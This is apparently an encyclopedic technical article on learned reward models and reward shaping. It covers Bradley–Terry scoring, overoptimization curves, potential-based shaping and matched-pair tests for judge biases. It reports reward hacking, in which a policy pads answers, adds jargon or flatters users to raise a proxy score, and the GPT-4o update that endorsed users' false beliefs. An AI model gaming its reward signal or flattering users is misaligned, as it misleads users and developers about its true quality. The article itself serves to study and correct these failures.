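# Reward shaping and spurious correlations in learned reward models

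## How learned judges train language models, and how they go wrong

Reward shaping means changing a reward signal to improve training, by rescaling it, adding or subtracting terms, or spreading it over steps. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that earned more. After a language model's initial training on text, developers use reinforcement learning to make its answers more helpful or better reasoned. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check an answer. Most other requests have no such check, so developers use a second model to score the answers.

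A judge is a learned model that scores or compares responses and whose verdicts serve as a reward. A reward model is a judge that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Some judges, called reasoning judges, write out an assessment before giving a verdict. The language model being trained is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy trains on the judge's score, which is called the proxy reward. Developers want the true reward, the quality that the score is meant to measure, but they usually can't measure it directly.

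### From preferences to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine answers to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers then replaced the last layer of a language model with 6 billion parameters with one that outputs a single number, and trained the model to predict the winners. Using human preferences as a reward in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

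The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into predictions:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If answer a scores 1.5 and answer b scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeler picks a is σ(1), or about 0.73. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked a and 1.31 if the labeler picked b. Training lowers the total loss, which moves the two scores apart when labelers agree and closer together when they split.

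The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so a single score means nothing on its own. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. Each comparison also carries very little information, because it records which answer won but not why. The labels are noisy too. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy.

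A developer can skip this training and prompt an existing language model to grade answers. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the known weaknesses of such judges, including a bias towards long answers and sensitivity to the order in which the answers appear.

### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy produces N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Raising N selects more strongly for high scores.

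Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, changes the policy itself. It samples responses and raises the probability of tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time) that led to a higher reward than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. A separate network called the critic, often as large as the policy, learns to predict this expected reward from an unfinished response.

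*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original work) and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6.

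Both algorithms normally come with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly into the training loss.

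### How a judge learns to reward length

A spurious feature is a property of a response, such as its length, that the judge rewards even though it does not itself make the response better. A judge can learn to reward such a feature from labelers who don't care about it. In an invented example, labelers make 100 comparisons, each between a longer and a shorter answer to the same question. They choose the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random. Longer answers are correct more often, because writers who know a subject tend to have more to say about it. The judge can detect only half of the errors that decide a comparison, so length helps it predict the labelers' choices when it misses an error.

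| Pairs | Correct answer | Judge can detect the error | Longer wins | Shorter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | longer | yes | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | shorter | yes | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | longer | no | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | shorter | no | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | both or neither | – | 25 | 25 |

In the 25 pairs with a detectable error, the judge learns to base its choice on the error. The judge can't detect a difference in correctness in the other 75 pairs, yet the longer answer won 45 of them. The best fit is a length bonus b with σ(b) = 45/75 = 0.6, which gives b ≈ 0.41. A judge that could detect every error would fit a bonus of zero.

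The bonus makes this judge more accurate on its training data. The judge picks the labeler's choice in 70 of the 100 pairs, whereas without the bonus it would have to guess on 75 of them and would get an average of 62.5 of the 100 right. Nothing in training removes the bonus, and it would also raise the judge's score on a test with similar pairs.

The length bonus becomes a problem when a policy trains on the score, because the policy can earn a higher score by padding its answers without making them more likely to be correct. Suppose the longer answers in the data had 100 extra words each, and the judge extends the bonus in proportion. Then 500 words of padding add about 2.0 to the score, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the padded version an 88% chance of beating the original, even though the labelers in the example would split evenly. This is called reward hacking, which means raising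 the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls.

Real preference data are harder to interpret, because people sometimes do prefer longer answers. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, observes that average users of the public ranking site Chatbot Arena prefer longer, complete answers, which they find more thorough and trustworthy. A judge's preference for length may therefore partly reflect what its labelers wanted, and a correlation alone can't separate that part from the spurious part. Length is the best-known case, but *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites evidence that reward models also give higher scores to heavier formatting and inherit value biases from the language models they start from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add politeness and agreement with the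 user, and argue that policies drift towards such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

### Overoptimization

The harm a spurious feature does depends on how hard the policy optimizes the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible answers of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, to which the reference policy assigns probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If we set the spurious scores to 0, 0 and 1 for illustration, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β), so the worst answer becomes more likely as β falls.

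| Policy | Share of the worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, which improves true quality. Strong optimization makes the rare answer that the proxy overrates more likely. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table.

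Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-N, and scored the results with both models. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

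The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-N curve thus peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues fitted that curve on samples of up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and fell more gently. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the KL penalty had only the effect of stopping the training early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, a proxy may learn that longer responses are better from data in which that holds, and keep rewarding length past the point where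 it does.

The gold model is itself a learned judge, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Not every flawed proxy produces the same curve, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks them all correctly. Errors do damage only when they favor particular behaviors, and depending on the errors, true reward may rise throughout or fall from the start.

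Accuracy can also fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. The sample is small, but on a larger set of 320 questions the fully trained model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy, and its answers were 86 words longer and had more citations and legal jargon. At step 45 the logged KL divergence from the reference policy was still below 0.01, so a low divergence does not prove that a model is safe.

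### Reward shaping and its four uses

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by hand-delivering rewards for movements increasingly close to swatting a wooden ball. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* traces the term's first appearance in print to Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". Skinner developed the method after his well-known 1938 book, in which rats learned to press levers without hand-shaping.

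Reward shaping in reinforcement learning has the same purpose as shaping in animal training but uses a different method. An animal trainer gradually raises the standard for a reward. A designer of a learning system instead adds a term F to the reward r, so that the system trains on r′ = r + F and gets some guidance long before it reaches a distant goal. The added term can become a goal in its own right. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added terms leave the best policy unchanged whatever the environment. Designers wrote the early shaping terms by hand, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)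 describes a gradual move towards terms that come from human feedback, reward models and other learned systems.

With a learned judge, reward shaping covers four operations:

- Rescaling changes how much a difference in score counts, for instance by flattening very high scores so that the policy gains little from chasing them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a rescaling too.
- Subtracting a bias takes a known spurious component, such as so many points per hundred words, out of the score.
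- Spreading a score over steps gives the policy feedback during a response and not only at its end. A process reward model, which scores each step of a response, is one source of such feedback.
- Shaping the judge's own training changes the signal from which the judge learns. A reasoning judge can itself learn by reinforcement learning, and the reward for its verdicts is then open to the same additions and corrections as any other.

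Each operation can make the signal more precise, but Yang and colleagues call shaping and hacking "fundamentally coupled" because every added component is also something new the policy can exploit. Corrections can easily go wrong too. In the invented length data, longer answers won 65 of the 100 comparisons. Someone who estimated the bias from that figure would subtract ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62, but the judge's actual bonus for length is 0.41. The corrected score would then penalize length by 0.21, and the policy would gain by leaving things out. Subtracting exactly 0.41 removes the incentive to pad, but it also lowers the judge's accuracy on the original pairs from 70% to 62.5%.

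In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, using an additional reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Lambert, who draws on the company's own account, the new reward overpowered the main ones, and the updated model endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. The update had done well in standard tests, and trial users had preferred it. Expert testers had remarked that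 the model "felt off", but no test in the release process measured flattery.

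## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

Some changes to a reward affect only how quickly a policy learns, while others change which policy is best. A designer who adds hints to speed up training wants to keep the best policy the same, but one who removes a length bias wants to change it, because the best policy under the biased reward pads its answers. A theorem from 1999 distinguishes these two kinds of change.

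### A bonus for riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because part of every lap headed towards the goal.

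Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, use a simplified example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. An agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. If each move to the right between positions also earns a 3-point bonus, the agent gains 2 points by stepping right and loses 1 by stepping back. It can then gain 1 point per round trip by moving back and forth between two neighboring positions. With unlimited time, this earns more than reaching the goal.

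A matching penalty of 3 points for every move to the left solves the problem. The round trip then gives +2 and −4, or −2 in total, the same as before the bonus. To get this balance everywhere, the designer can assign each position a number and add the change in that number to the rider's reward for each move.

### The theorem and its proof

In reinforcement learning, a policy in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. For a language model that writes one token at a time, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

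Let Φ, the potential function, assign a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem holds that a policy is optimal under r + F exactly when it is optimal under r, whatever numbers Φ contains. To see why, add up the shaping terms along three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

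The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. After N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state, so no action can affect it. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount. The policies keep their order, and one that was 5 points short of the optimum is still 5 points short.

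*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added term can make the best policy worse in some environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relied on a strong assumption about which transitions are possible, which Jenner and colleagues weakened in 2022. Because the converse concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, a designer can often make other changes without harm in a particular task, such as lowering the reward of an action that no optimal policy takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of harmless changes for a given task. Using these additional changes usually requires some knowledge of the optimal policy, which training is supposed to find.

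Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the optimal policies. Adding a constant c at every step of an endless discounted task does too, because it equals shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task that ends, adding a constant can change which policy is optimal. For example, adding 0.01 points per token without discounting creates a length bonus, since a 300-token answer gains 3 points and a 600-token answer gains 6. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for reward code written by language models, where repeated bonuses per step can favor long episodes.

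### Episodes that end and potentials that change

A language model's responses end, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible final states. Entering the first earns 0 points and entering the second earns 100. The designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, while the state before them has a potential of 0. After shaping, entering the first earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, and the shaped reward is higher for the worse state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

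Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaping term on the last step then cancels the potential the policy has built up. An earlier proposal left out the shaping term on the last step, but the return then still includes the potential of the state before the end. Grześ's rule also covers episodes that stop because of a time limit. A response cut off at its token limit therefore needs a final potential of zero, although the same unfinished text can keep its ordinary potential in a response that continues.

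Suppose a designer uses a judge's score for the unfinished response as the potential, with γ = 1, but forgets to set the potential to zero when the response ends. The shaping terms then add up to the judge's score for the finished response minus its score for the bare prompt. The shaping was meant as a hint, but it now acts as a second reward for the whole answer, with all of the judge's biases.

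The original theorem also assumed that Φ stays fixed during training, so it did not cover potentials that are learned along the way. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that Φ may change as long as each shaping term uses the potential a state had when the policy visited it. If a state had a potential of 2 on arrival, the next shaping term must subtract 2, even if an update has since raised the potential to 5. Subtracting 5 would leave an uncancelled −3 in the sum. Under this rule the potential never has to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this with random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

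### What shaping does to learning

Since potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, any benefit must come from its effect on training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for methods that keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts its table at the values of Φ. A fixed potential thus works as a first guess at how good each state is. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because the starting values can't reflect later changes.

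The ideal potential Φ(s) is V*(s), the best return achievable from state s. With Φ = V*, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest expected immediate reward. V* is unknown before training, but a rough estimate helps. On a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, which shortened learning substantially.

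A poorly chosen potential slows learning but does not change which policies are optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, where they learn a potential from the judgments of a small, error-prone model whose mislabeled comparisons make the shaping reward less useful.

Training runs stop long before they reach an optimum, and a language model never samples most of the responses it could write, so two rewards with the same best policy can produce different policies in practice. A hint that leads the policy to correct answers early may reduce padding in a short run, but if the underlying reward still favors it, further training pushes the policy back towards padding.

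### A whole response as one action

Most training with a judge gives one score to a complete response. We can then treat the prompt x as the only state and the whole response y as a single action, after which the episode ends. The final potential must be zero, so the shaping term becomes

F = γ·0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x).

When the whole response counts as one action, potential-based shaping only adds a number that depends on the prompt. The same is true when each token counts as an action, because with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the shaping terms over the whole response add up to −Φ(x), where x is the prompt.

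The KL penalty complicates the picture, because the policy no longer simply maximizes the reward R. For a given prompt, it maximizes the average of R(x,y) minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The optimal policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, solve it for the reward, which gives R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

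β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy affects only the KL divergence in this expression. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π = π* is the unique best choice.

Adding a number b(x) to the reward of every response multiplies each term exp(R/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(b(x)/β), so the factors cancel. The theorem therefore still holds with the KL penalty for one-step problems.

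With a KL penalty, changing the scale of the reward can change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, since only the ratio R/β enters the formula, so a larger reward scale lets the policy move further from the reference. Without the penalty, a larger scale leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose the reference policy gives three answers to a question with equal probability. The judge scores a short correct answer at 1.0, a long correct answer at 1.4 and a long wrong answer at 1.2. The scores contain 0.2 points for correctness and 0.4 for length, so the long wrong answer outranks the short correct one. With β = 0.2, the formula gives these probabilities:

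| Reward | Short, correct | Long, correct | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| judge's scores: 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 added to every score | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| every score doubled | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 subtracted from the long answers | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Adding 3 to every score leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling every score is equivalent to halving β to 0.1, and raises the probability of a long answer from 91% to 98%. The probability of a correct answer also rises, from 76% to 88%, because the answer with the highest score happens to be correct. Subtracting 0.4 from the scores of the long answers makes the two correct answers equally likely and the long wrong answer less likely than either.

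The ratio between any two probabilities explains all of these results:

π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) × exp((R(x,a) − R(x,b))/β).

The best policy depends only on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A judge that adds 2 points to every answer to a cooking question and none to answers to legal questions is biased, but the bias doesn't change which answer to a given question scores highest. If the judge instead prefers the longer of two answers to the same question, it rewards the policy for padding.

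Removing a length preference means changing the difference in score between a long and a short answer to the same prompt. Potential-based shaping leaves every such difference unchanged, and rescaling keeps the order of the scores, so neither can remove the preference from the optimum. Any method that does remove a spurious preference must give up the guarantee of an unchanged optimum. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about methods that target one bias at a time, noting that these corrections break the invariance under prompt-only shifts that potential-based shaping respects.

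Debiasing gives up the guarantee on purpose, because the optimum under the judge's original scores was the problem. But the designer then has no theorem to protect against a wrong correction. In the example, subtracting 0.7 instead of 0.4 gives the short correct answer 77% of the probability and the equally correct long answer only 17%. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes this correction from the right one.

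A change that preserves the best policy can still affect a real training run with a judge. If the designer adds a constant to all of a prompt's scores, PPO's critic has to learn it, and until it does, the constant adds noise to the updates. GRPO cancels the constant immediately by subtracting the group's average score. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any doubling of the judge's scores, so doubling them does not act like halving β. Instead, the weight of a given score gap against the KL penalty depends on the spread of the whole group. A gap of 0.2 counts twice as much when the standard deviation is 0.1 as when it is 0.2.

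### What preferences leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in score, so the rewards R(x,y) and R(x,y) + b(x) predict the same preferences, and more data can't distinguish them. This does no harm, because both rewards have the same optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this invariance to derive a training method. It substitutes R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x) into the Bradley–Terry formula. The term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

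Other gaps in the data do affect the policy, including one that concerns the scale of rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that labelers choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The difference therefore reflects how consistently labelers choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. If 88% of labelers prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, but only 73% prefer an answer with the correct drug dose to the same answer with a wrong one, a perfectly fitted reward model would penalize the typo twice as heavily as the wrong dose. Training on that reward would then put more pressure on the policy to avoid typos than to avoid wrong doses.

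Developers usually test reward models by checking which of two answers gets the higher score, but this test can't detect errors of scale. Lamparth and colleagues stress that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies. Doubling the scores, as in the table, changes the policy, and stretching them unevenly can change it more. If the judge had scored the short correct answer at 1.0, the long wrong one at 1.2 and the long correct one at 3.0, the ranking would be the same, but the long correct answer would get more than 99.9% of the probability.

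Preference data can also fail to show which feature earned the preference. Suppose every comparison pairs a long correct answer with a short wrong one, and labelers choose the long correct answer 73% of the time. The reward model has to score that answer 1 point higher, but it fits the data equally well whether the point goes to correctness, to length, or is split between them in any proportion. These splits give different results when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, but the data contain no such pair, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which split is right. Unlike a prompt-only shift, the choice of split changes the optimal policy.

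### Learned rewards that already contain shaping

A reward model may contain shaping that nobody intended. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider labelers who compare short stretches of behavior, such as a few moves towards a goal. The standard assumption is that labelers prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. In one of their examples, every move has a reward of −1 and both stretches are two moves long, so both sums are −2. One stretch heads for the goal, and the other leaves the agent 4 points worse off than optimal play would have. Under the standard assumption, labelers would be equally likely to choose either stretch, although most people would surely choose the one that heads for the goal.

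Knox and colleagues assume instead that labelers judge by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available. A model trained on such preferences learns the optimal advantage

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Q*(s,a) is also the expected value of r + γV*(s′), so A* is the expected value of r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping with Φ = V*, the ideal potential. A developer who mistakes A* for the reward and trains on it will still get the right optimal policies, and may learn them quickly.

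The result assumes an exact A*, in which the best action in every state has a value of zero. A learned version contains errors. If these make the total reward around a loop of states positive, the policy can collect more reward by repeating the loop, as in the bicycle example. A text can't return to an earlier state, because every token makes it longer, but errors that add a little to the value of each token would similarly reward length.

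Reward and advantage rank single answers to the same prompt the same way, because they differ only by V*(x), which depends on the prompt alone. The distinction matters in conversations, where chat models are often trained on one reply at a time as if nothing followed it, which amounts to setting γ to zero. This looks like a mistake if the learned score is a reward in a longer exchange, but Knox and colleagues argue that it is better to treat the score as an advantage. If labelers have already considered where a reply leads, choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is the right policy.

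Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Imitation* that when a language model trains to imitate example answers, the log-probability it gives each token equals an implied reward plus a shaping term, V(s′) − V(s), where V is a value function. Using these log-probabilities as rewards favors short answers, because a log-probability is never positive and a longer answer adds up more of them. The shaping terms sum to a number fixed by the prompt, so the preference comes from the implied reward and remains when the shaping is removed. Li and colleagues offset it by subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through training, but this subtraction is no longer potential-based shaping of the original reward.

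Hidden shaping also makes reward models hard to compare, since two models can produce very different numbers and still lead to the same best policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a potential-based term. Their measure, EPIC, averages over randomly drawn states and actions to cancel any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return is lost when a policy is trained on one reward and evaluated on the other, provided the comparison covers the situations the policies will encounter.

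The random draws can combine states that never follow one another in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward must then score transitions unlike any in its training data, and that these scores may be meaningless.

For whole responses, the equivalent procedure is to subtract each prompt's average score and correlate what remains. In the three-answer example, the judge's scores before and after the length correction have a correlation of exactly 0, so the distance between them is 0.71. Doubling the judge's scores gives a distance of 0 from the originals. Yet with β fixed at 0.2, doubling cuts the probability of the short correct answer from 9% to 2%, so two judges at a distance of 0 can train different policies.

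## Finding what a judge wrongly rewards

A judge can rely on length and still predict labelers' choices well, so high accuracy on preference data doesn't prove it is unbiased. To find a bias, a developer can change one feature of a response, keep the rest the same and see whether the score changes. This matched-pair test requires the developer to decide beforehand how an ideal judge would rank the two versions.

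### Pairs that differ in one feature

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used matched pairs to find out whether reward models dislike hedging. They took questions with known answers and scored each answer twice, once stated directly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A lower score for the hedged version does not prove a bias, because a reader may reasonably prefer a correct answer without the hedge. Fein and colleagues therefore wrote down the ranking they would expect from an unbiased judge that can answer the questions:

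correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong.

Under this ranking, hedging never raises the rank of a correct answer or lowers the rank of a wrong one. A judge that takes 1 point off every hedged answer violates the ranking, because it scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. If correct answers normally score less than 1 point above wrong ones, the judge also scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

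Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the ideal ranking has to come from somewhere else. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, took it from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They define a reward model's bias strength towards a feature A as

B(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

over prompts x and matched responses y. They count A as a bias if B(A) is above zero while Claude picks the version with A less than half the time. This definition misses any bias that the two models share.

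A fixed phrase is easy to add, but adding flattery or jargon requires a language model to rewrite the response, and the model may also fix typos or tighten sentences. Suppose a reward model scores a response 1.0, then 1.5 after a rewriter turns it into a bulleted list. If the rewriter then turns the list back into prose and that version scores 1.3, the list accounts for only 0.2 points of the gain and the rewriter's other edits account for 0.3. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes two opposite instructions for flattery, one to make a response more agreeable and one to remove the agreeable language. Wang and colleagues also rewrite both members of each pair, and they use rewriters from three companies so that one model's tendencies don't determine the result.

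The result of a test can depend heavily on the prompts. Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. On a broad mix of prompts, it had almost no preference for lists (0.02 points). On requests for how-to guides, the preference was 2.30 points, enough under the Bradley–Terry formula to raise the probability of choosing the list from 50% to 91%.

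### Why pooled correlations mislead

A cheaper check takes existing responses and correlates their scores with a feature such as length. If the developer pools the responses to all prompts, the correlation can have the wrong sign, as in this invented case:

| Prompt | Words in three responses | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 20, 40, 60 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
| How does a bill become law? | 220, 240, 260 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

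Within each prompt, the judge takes off 0.2 points for every extra 20 words, so the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers it is +0.95, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect what the policy learns, so training on these scores would teach it to write shorter answers. A developer who trusted the pooled figure would subtract about 0.95 points per 100 words, nearly doubling the judge's existing penalty of 1 point per 100 words.

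The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations is large in real data too. Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and scored them with five reward models. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled the prompts, but 0.10 within prompts. One reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a within-prompt correlation of −0.06 but a pooled correlation of +0.37 on RewardBench 2. Those two figures come from different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the difference.

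A within-prompt correlation still can't separate length from the features that accompany it, which may be real quality or something else spurious. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. On such data, a judge that rewards agreement would appear to penalize length, and a developer would need matched pairs to distinguish the two.

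### Five reward models under test

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. Three of the newer models come from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute (AllenAI in the table).

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers verbose correct answer to wrong one | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
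|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

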